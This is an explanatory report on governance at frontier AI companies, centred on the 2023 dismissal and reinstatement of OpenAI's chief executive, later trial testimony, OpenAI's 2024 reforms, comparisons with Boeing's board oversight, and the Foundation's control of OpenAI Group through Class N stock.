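# Corporate Governance Reforms at Frontier AI Companies: Nonprofit Control, Conflict-of-Interest Policies, Board Committees and Whistleblower Hotlines

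## The firing of Sam Altman and the reforms announced afterwards

Corporate governance is the set of rules and offices that determine who runs a company, who supervises them, and who can replace them. It has drawn unusual attention at the companies building the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, because the people in charge may also have to decide whether to sell a powerful and possibly dangerous model. To avoid leaving that decision to people with purely commercial motives, the companies have tried various arrangements, including a charity that controls the business, a trust that elects directors, safety committees, conflict-of-interest rules, and hotlines through which staff can report wrongdoing.

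Much of the public evidence on how these governance mechanisms work begins with 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A law firm reviewed the events for the new board, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced governance reforms.

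### Boards, charities and companies

A board of directors is the small group of people with final legal authority over an organisation. In May 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described the role of a charity's board to a federal jury in Oakland, California, during a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. Schizer testified that the board oversees the charity's officers and employees rather than managing the organisation itself, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of that oversight, and that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive if it finds that person is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his criticisms of OpenAI rested on facts they had asked him to assume, but his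 account of what boards do is standard.

Directors owe their organisation fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care (to inform themselves and think before deciding) and loyalty (to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own). Schizer said that directors of a charity also owe fidelity to its mission.

Forms of organisation differ mainly in what their directors must pursue and who can remove them. Shareholders own an ordinary company, elect its directors and expect a profit. A charity, or nonprofit corporation, has no owners. Its directors serve its mission and often choose their own successors, so no investor can vote them out. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders whose charter also names a public purpose. Its directors must balance the shareholders' returns, that purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's activities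 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that performs as well as people or better across a wide variety of tasks) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise capital and left the charity in charge of it. Lawyers and regulators call this nonprofit control, meaning a charity's legal power to appoint and remove a company's directors, whatever share of the company it owns. The charity, then called OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, when a restructuring turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group. In 2023 the charity's board was the only one that mattered, and it hired and fired the chief executive. Tasha McCauley, who joined that board in 2018, testified at the Musk trial that she had thought it was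 "structured to resist pressure from investors".

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members on the day of the dismissal. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were independent directors, which at OpenAI then meant they neither worked for the company nor held equity in it. They were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted Altman out and told him on a video call on Friday 17 November.

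In *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, posted the same day, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities, but gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. It expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit.

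Over the weekend investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital worked to bring Altman back. He returned to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday, but the directors turned him down and replaced Murati, who had been pressing for his return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief. The same day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wished to follow them. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that by the end of Monday 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. It also reported that investors were exploring legal action and that customers had begun to sound out rival AI companies. The employees wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according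 to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. Sutskever also signed the letter. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. The new "initial" board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not at first regain their board seats. Microsoft, which had no one on the old board, gained a non-voting observer. At the end of the month, Altman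 and Taylor promised staff a larger board, an independent review and better governance, and Altman noted that the company had not lost a single employee (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

### Why the dismissal did not last

The board had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive throughout, and nobody overruled it. OpenAI, Inc. had no shareholders who could vote the directors out, and no court intervened. The directors agreed to leave, as Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* is one of the fullest first-hand accounts of the affair.

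The directors had no hold over the staff and technology that made OpenAI worth controlling. Nearly all the staff were ready to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them and already had rights to OpenAI's existing technology. If the directors had stood firm, they would have kept control of an organisation with very few staff, while much of OpenAI's work could have carried on inside Microsoft, where the charity's board would have had no say.

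Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives told the board that without Altman OpenAI would be destroyed, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. As he recalled, Toner replied with something to the effect that it would be consistent. A charity exists for its purpose, so its directors could in principle judge that losing the company would serve that purpose better than leaving it under a leader they do not trust. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He told the jury in 2026 that he had backed Altman's reinstatement to try to save the company.

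Another reading is that the board failed through poor execution. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed that to the directors' inexperience in board matters. They refused to give specific reasons, so staff who might have sympathised had nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. The staff letter objected to how the board fired him as well as to the decision itself. It seems quite possible that a board with a documented case, ready to publish, would have kept the support of more staff and of its own interim chief. The record leaves it much less clear whether such a board could have held out against Microsoft's offer to hire the whole workforce. This matters for judging the reforms, because better procedure can prevent a rushed, unexplained firing but can't stop a large investor from making such an offer. Three years later, Stokel-Walker took the structural view that the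 mechanisms for overseeing these companies "may not be as powerful as they appear".

### The former directors' testimony

The details behind the board's statement about Altman's candour came out gradually over the following years, partly through the press. The former directors gave their accounts under oath at the Musk trial. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose, and his lawyers called the former directors to show that the charity's board had not been able to supervise the business.

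Toner's video testimony to the jury was largely about what the board was told. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her saying that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 from social media. According to a Business Insider report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she heard about it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both accounts, management had not told the board about what became the company's most important product. Shivon Zilis, a director until earlier in 2023 and a close associate of Musk, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

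Other examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review potentially risky models before release. Local News Matters (2026) reported Toner's testimony that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without the safety board's approval. She also testified that GPT-4 Turbo was released in November 2023 without the safety board's review, after Altman had told OpenAI's directors that none was necessary. She said Altman had not given the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of the company's products, and that she "was used to the board not being informed about things."

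McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Such doubts are a serious problem for a part-time board, which learns most of what it knows about the company from the chief executive and the people who report to him.

The internal complaints came mainly through Sutskever. At the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He believed at the time that dismissing Altman was the right response.

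The memo looked weaker after OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about it. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had repeated her second-hand account of how Altman left an earlier job, and had not checked it with the person who told her. The memo also discussed GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board, but he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through a review or whether Altman had opposed one. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

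There was also personal friction over a paper on AI safety that Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which discussed criticism of OpenAI. Altman raised it with her while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, a direct competitor, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director. He had talked with Altman about asking Toner to leave the board and at one point supported the idea, but within weeks he voted with her to fire Altman.

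Altman rejected the former directors' account. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). He attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings", criticised how the board had handled his removal, and said "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it (The Mendocino Voice). OpenAI argued more broadly that Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was using the suit to damage a rival (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

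The jury found for OpenAI and Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). The case was about the charity's purpose and assets, so the verdict does not decide whether the board had good grounds to fire Altman. The sworn accounts are substantial evidence on that question, particularly those of Sutskever and Murati, who both ended up supporting his return and had no lost board fight to avenge. But the four witnesses are not fully independent, because much of Sutskever's material came from Murati and much of the board's case came from Sutskever.

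### The WilmerHale review

The new board's first formal step was to commission the promised review. A special committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, interviewed several law firms and retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Neither man had taken part in the dismissal, but both got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, so the committee that hired the firm was not neutral.

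The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and read more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of what they had found:

- The cause of the dismissal was a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. The reason was not worry about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
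- The board's statement of 17 November accurately recounted its decision and its reasons.
- The directors believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilise the company.
- They acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no advance notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no opportunity to respond.
- They acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

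The last finding means only that the old board was free to fire Altman and the new board was free to keep him, because a board with broad discretion may dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it. The finding on the November statement confirms that the directors gave their true reasons, but does not settle whether they were right about Altman's candour.

The finding on safety can be reconciled with Toner's later testimony, though the two seem at odds. She complained that Altman did not tell the board the truth, and some of her examples happened to involve safety reviews. A lawyer could fairly classify that complaint as a matter of trust rather than safety. But the two are hard to separate at a charity whose mission is to develop AI safely, and someone who read only the summary would not know that the dispute had involved safety reviews.

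OpenAI did not release the full report, as O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press noted. Gerut (2024) pointed out on the day, in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, that the summary also did not explain what caused the loss of trust. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. Altman apologised for his handling of a dispute with a former director. Toner and McCauley responded jointly that, as they had told the investigators, "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Outsiders could not check whether the investigators had tested and rejected that charge or had considered it irrelevant.

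### The reforms of March 2024

OpenAI announced its governance reforms together with the summary. Altman returned to the board the same day, which brought it to seven members.

| Reform | What OpenAI announced | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| New directors | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart | How the board had selected them |
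| Governance guidelines | A new set | The contents |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | A stronger version of the existing policy | What counts as a conflict, who decides, and what follows |
| Whistleblower hotline | An anonymous channel for all employees and contractors | Who receives the reports and what they must do with them |
| Board committees | Several more, including one on mission and strategy | The other committees' names, and the members and powers of all of them |

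The announcement described the last four items in a few lines. Tong and Tiwary of Reuters reported that the board "gave few details about those improvements" and that the stronger conflict policy would apply to a chief executive who had invested in many other companies.

Some of the reforms address weaknesses the crisis exposed. Sutskever, a director as well as the chief scientist, had resorted to a disappearing email to warn his colleagues about the chief executive. An anonymous hotline might give a more junior employee a safer way to raise concerns, provided the reports reach someone the chief executive does not control. Written guidelines could slow a board inclined to act within days. The new directors had sat on the boards of large companies, experience Sutskever thought the old board lacked.

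The new directors had less experience of AI safety. In November Taylor had promised a board whose expertise would range "from technology to safety to policy", but in March OpenAI described the newcomers' backgrounds as technology, nonprofits and board governance. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified in 2026 that she was worried because the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

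None of the announced measures changed the balance of power that had led to Altman's reinstatement. OpenAI's staff could still accept jobs at Microsoft if it offered them, and Microsoft was still free to do so. The board also adopted the reforms itself, and the announcement named no outside body to check whether the board carried them out.

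## What makes a governance reform binding

Apart from the appointment of new directors, OpenAI's March 2024 reforms were promises that its board had made and could withdraw. The board may well have kept them, but a company can announce a reform without giving up any freedom to act. A reform constrains a company only when it stops the people in charge from doing something they want to do, or makes it harder or riskier. A safety committee that has approved every product so far may be a real check that has not yet reviewed a dangerous product, or it may be a formality, and the company's press release would not show which.

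Five questions help to tell the two apart:

1. Is the reform written down and published, in enough detail that a reader could tell whether the company had broken it?
2. Do the people who hold the new power get the information and staff they need to use it?
3. Are they independent of the people they check? This depends largely on who appoints them, who pays them and who can dismiss them.
4. Has anyone used the power against management's wishes?
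5. Can anyone outside the company enforce it?

A board's power to act does not make up for a lack of reliable information or outside support. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had clear power to remove the chief executive and used it, but by their own account they lacked reliable information, and nobody outside the company was in a position to back them up.

Publishing a policy also does little to bind a company if the text leaves every choice open, because the company can then hardly break it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision.

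The question about use is the hardest for a company to answer with words alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that a power to stop an AI system that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They would rather a company say honestly that it has not yet stopped anything than describe its process.

### How easily a company can undo a promise

Promises also differ in their legal form. The table lists these forms from easiest to hardest for a company to undo.

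| Form | Who can undo it | Who can act if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | The company, at any time | Usually nobody, unless the post deceived customers or investors |
| Internal policy | The board or the managers who adopted it | The board; outsiders may never see the policy |
| Contract | The company and the other party, if both agree | The other party, in court |
| Charter provision | The board and the shareholders, by a vote | Mainly the shareholders, in court |
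| Agreement with a regulator | The company only with the regulator's consent, though many agreements expire | The regulator |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names, usually a regulator or prosecutor |

This ranking is only a rule of thumb. If two companies would both profit from dropping a term in their contract, they can drop it without asking anyone else. A charter provision gives little protection if one friendly shareholder holds most of the votes, but a lot if a shareholder with a different purpose can block any change. A regulator may decide not to enforce its agreement. A vague statute can also bind a company less tightly than a precise contract.

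Some promises are internal policies backed by legal penalties. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. But the company still writes the framework, and Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without explaining why.

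A promise can become more binding over time. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to American banking before the United States had a central bank. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumours spread about them and could suspend or expel those that failed the examination. Statute later took over that work. They propose the same order for AI companies. A company would first publish its promise, which it can do alone, then sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop certain actions, and finally be bound by law.

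### The Justice Department's test for compliance programmes

American prosecutors regularly judge internal reforms when they decide whether to charge a company, what penalty to seek and what obligations to impose. Those decisions depend partly on whether the company had a serious compliance programme, meaning an internal system for preventing and detecting wrongdoing. To assess this, prosecutors use the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which has three central questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice.

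Most of the guide consists of more specific questions under those three headings, meant to separate a working programme from what the department calls a "paper program". Can compliance staff reach the board directly, and do senior managers sit in on those meetings? Has the company ever refused them resources, and on what grounds? How does spending on their technology compare with spending on finding new business? Has anyone used the hotline, and does the company test it by following a report from start to finish? Prosecutors also ask whether compliance concerns have ever led to a deal being "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized".

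The department describes these questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula". It does not treat misconduct as proof that a programme failed, because no programme can prevent every crime. If the programme caught the misconduct in time for the company to fix and report it, prosecutors should count that strongly in the programme's favour.

The department kept this approach in March 2026, when it issued its first corporate enforcement policy covering all its criminal work. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that companies must still run effective programmes and look for the root causes of misconduct. But prosecutors apply the test only when they are investigating a possible crime. They might never apply it to an AI company that released a dangerous model too early, because the release might not be a crime.

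### Caremark and the liability of directors

Under the law of Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI Group and many other large American companies, directors can be held personally liable for failing to oversee the company. The test comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. They sue on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company.

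For years such claims almost always failed at the first stage. The best-known exception is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on serious warnings. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Blue Bell's managers had safety procedures and government inspectors visited the plants, but neither amounted to board oversight of food safety, the company's most important risk.

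Shareholders of the aircraft maker Boeing brought the next case, suing its directors after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn let the case proceed against the board, though she called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" (quoted in Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight*, 2021). According to Fortune (2021), she faulted the directors for never seriously trying to set up a way for the board itself to monitor safety. She was ruling on the shareholders' allegations, which were never tested at trial. The parties settled for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and a set of governance reforms, and the court approved the settlement in March 2022.

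In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew off another 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again, but this time Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Boeing's board now had a safety committee, discussed safety at every meeting, and received a steady flow of reports on defects, suppliers and missing records. Zurn held that Delaware law does not make directors liable "merely because a general risk materialized". Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that for a warning to make directors liable, it must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.

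Caremark therefore gives a board a strong reason to set up a system for overseeing central risks and to pay attention to it, but a much weaker reason to make sure that the system works. It has two further limits for AI companies. First, people harmed by an AI model could not use Caremark to sue for their own losses and would have to rely on other laws. Zurn acknowledged in 2021 that the crashes' primary victims were the passengers and their families, but a Caremark suit compensates the company for its own losses. Second, Larkin and colleagues distinguish business risks, which directors may weigh as they see fit, from clear legal obligations, which they may not choose to break. Where few laws dictate how to test or release a model, a court could well treat most decisions about AI safety as business risks. A new statute setting such rules would change that, making the directors' own duty stricter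 in addition to imposing any penalties it contained.

### The five questions applied to Boeing

Zurn had to decide whether Boeing's directors had acted in bad faith, which is a separate question from whether their reforms worked inside the company. The best evidence on the reforms comes from an expert panel that Congress ordered in 2020 and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, convened in March 2023. The panel, which included NASA safety specialists, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven staff surveys and held over 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel did not investigate individual accidents, including the door-plug failure.

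Boeing's board had no safety committee before the 737 MAX crashes. In 2019 it created the Aerospace Safety Committee and split the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and the company opened Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports. In 2020 the board adopted a rule allowing it to take back bonuses from executives who compromised safety, and in 2021 the company appointed a chief aerospace safety officer.

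Boeing put most of this in writing, some of it in forms much stronger than a blog post. The reforms Zurn lists with the 2022 settlement include the safety committee and a commitment to at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing's internal documents were easier to change. In August 2023 Boeing replaced the words "we make safety our top priority" in its safety policy with "safety is our foundation", although Congress had told the FAA in 2020 to require manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics naming safety as the highest priority. The new wording does not necessarily mean that Boeing cared less about safety, but the company could make the change on its own. The panel also found that Boeing had revised its main safety manual with no explanation beyond the words "Major Rewrite".

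Zurn counted at least 23 safety committee meetings between January 2022 and July 2024, about one every six weeks, and described regular reports to the committee on risks, recent incidents and repairs. It is less certain what those reports measured. Boeing tracked how many employees had completed safety training but not whether they had learned anything. In December 2023 managers told the committee that staff had filed fewer Speak Up reports than in the previous year. That could mean there were fewer problems or that staff had less faith in the portal. The panel's interviews make the second explanation plausible, since employees doubted that the portal was anonymous and preferred to raise problems with their managers.

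The committee's members were independent directors with relevant expertise, but independence was weaker further down the company. Managers who controlled employees' pay and promotion could also end up investigating safety reports from within their own chain of command. More than a thousand Boeing employees do inspections, design approvals and related work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised this unit to protect its members from pressure, and the FAA's panel thought the new arrangement was better, but it still saw room for retaliation through salaries and layoff rankings. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones, despite the change "on paper".

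The evidence is less clear on whether anyone used the new powers against management's wishes. Larkin and colleagues note that the board agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. This is the most encouraging evidence, but managers may have proposed the slowdown themselves. When the panel asked for data on whether the measures to protect the FAA's delegates were working, Boeing produced none, and members concluded that the company was not actively checking. Executives also had little money at stake, since product safety accounted for about 4% of the company's annual bonus award for 2022.

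Boeing differed most from an AI company in its exposure to outside enforcement. In January 2021 it signed an agreement with the Justice Department to resolve a criminal charge, with a $243.6 million penalty, more than $2 billion in compensation and compliance duties. That May it agreed to pay the FAA about $27 million over problems with suppliers, or $17 million if it completed certain corrections. In the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one. But having a regulator does not guarantee enforcement. FAA staff told the panel that their own managers had sometimes reached agreements with Boeing that overruled the team overseeing the company, without consulting that team.

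Boeing's reforms look stronger in the boardroom than on the factory floor. Federal investigators found that the door plug blew off because workers had removed its bolts during a repair, had not put them back, and had made no record of removing them. Without that record, the safety committee could not have learned of the removal from a report. The accident alone does not prove that the reforms were useless, but together with the panel's findings it suggests that an independent, expert and well-briefed committee can still miss important problems if the people below it do not report them.

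### Paper programmes and unseen oversight

The Boeing cases give some support to the objection that tests like these reward paperwork. After the first ruling, *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) stressed that directors should document their oversight in a form they could give to shareholders. Five years later, such documents helped Boeing's directors win. The plaintiffs had filled 95 pages of their complaint with routine reports to the board, and Zurn warned that their theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Her reasoning is sound, because directors would otherwise have an incentive to learn as little as possible. But it also means that a board can protect itself with extensive records whether or not anyone acts on them.

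The objection applies most strongly to the question about publication, since a company can publish a fine policy and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work, which graded documents rather than conduct, and it also applies to other public scorecards of AI companies. The objection is less persuasive about use and outside enforcement, because delaying a profitable product costs money, and so does giving a regulator the right to impose a fine. Managers could still let a committee win a minor dispute for appearances, so the importance of the decision matters.

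On the other hand, real oversight may leave little public trace. Companies have good reasons to keep some of it confidential, such as protecting security details and staff who complain. Much of it may also be quiet persuasion. Rosenbacke and colleagues reckon that bank supervisors use their milder powers, such as sending a letter, a thousand times for every time they use their strongest. If an AI company's safety committee persuaded managers to postpone a release for a month, outsiders might never hear of it. The lack of a publicly known veto is therefore weak evidence that a committee is a formality.

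Outsiders cannot assume that unseen oversight is working. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, though never the strongest. Its supervision was not enough, and the public had little means of knowing that before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish effective private oversight from a formality, and most of them would not require a company to publish its secrets:

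- Dated records, made before each decision, of who objected and what changed as a result. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of outright stops, because frequent stops may only mean that earlier checks are poor. A company could publish the totals and let an independent person read the details.
- A rehearsal, with an outsider watching, in which the people who hold the power to stop a system actually stop one. The Justice Department's idea of following a report through the hotline is a smaller version of this.
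- Interviews with staff by someone the company does not control. This is how the FAA's panel learned that employees distrusted Speak Up, although some of them mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them first.
- The later careers of people who objected, including their pay, their promotions and whether they still work there.

Without evidence of this kind, the truth may emerge only through a lawsuit. Toner's account of releases that bypassed OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board reached a jury in 2026. In 2023, an outsider could easily have believed that the safety board was working well out of public view.

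## How the OpenAI nonprofit controls the company

The nonprofit's control of the business is probably the hardest of OpenAI's governance promises to undo, because it rests on the company's charter and on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business, although it received only about a quarter of the shares. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so if they overruled the company, they would usually be reversing their own decisions.

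### The restructuring of 2025

From 2019 the original charity managed OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary directly, so its board had the final say over the whole enterprise.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A new PBC would run the business, and the charity would hire its own staff to work on health care, education and science. The charity would have kept some shares but had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group is a campaign by lawyers, AI policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring. Its comparison of the old structure, the plan and the outcome is the most detailed available.

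| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's power over the business | Managed it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and removes the company's directors; approves safety decisions |
| Charity's share of the equity | About 2%, according to press reports | Roughly 9–19%, based on press reports | 26% at the start, with a right to more if the share price rises enough |
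| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Through the charity's management of it | Almost none | Through the charity's remaining powers and 20 specific commitments |

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept the plan. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. Delaware is OpenAI's legal home, and its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help.

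On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to California's attorney general ten days later, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to serious deliberation, consultation with civic leaders, and engagement with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the attorneys general more credit, describing the change as the result of their "engagement and prompting". This account is plausible because either attorney general could have challenged the original plan in court.

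OpenAI's recapitalization, which changed who holds which kinds of shares, took effect on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments from OpenAI. These commitments appear in OpenAI's memorandum with California and in Delaware's Statement of No Objection, together known as the restructuring agreements.

### What Class N stock does

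OpenAI Group now has its own board, which runs the company and chooses its chief executive. The Foundation's board influences that choice only indirectly, by deciding who sits on the company's board.

That power comes from a special class of shares, Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds this stock. It can also remove them. In addition, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to do any of six things:

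1. Amend its corporate governance guidelines.
2. Amend the article of its charter that states its mission.
3. Agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales of a company, or a sale of material assets of the group as a whole.
4. Issue more Class N stock.
5. Issue or create other shares with a vote on electing directors. There is an exception for Class B common stock, which the company can authorise freely and can issue to make acquisitions.
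6. Change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

These approvals mainly protect the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Without them, OpenAI Group could issue new voting shares to outvote the Foundation, or merge into another company where the Foundation had no special rights. OpenAI Group does not need the Foundation's approval for most business decisions, such as setting prices, lobbying governments or replacing its chief executive. The exception is safety and security, where a committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release. On other matters, if the Foundation disagrees with the company, it has to persuade the company's directors or replace them.

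The Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares in some other way
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

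A notice that leaves out required information does not count, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. This gives the attorney general time and information but no veto, so the office would have to persuade a court to stop a change. The parties agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would hear their disputes. Unlike many settlements with regulators, the memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing.

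### Control without ownership

The Foundation started with 26% of OpenAI Group's equity, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. A 26% stake would not ordinarily let a shareholder choose the whole board. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post from a company-formation business, reports that OpenAI Group's charter authorises about 23.4 billion shares, but only the Class N stock carries the power to appoint directors.

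*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation would therefore keep that power even if it sold all its ordinary shares. The gap between control and ownership was even wider under the old structure, when the charity ran the whole business with a reported 2% of the equity.

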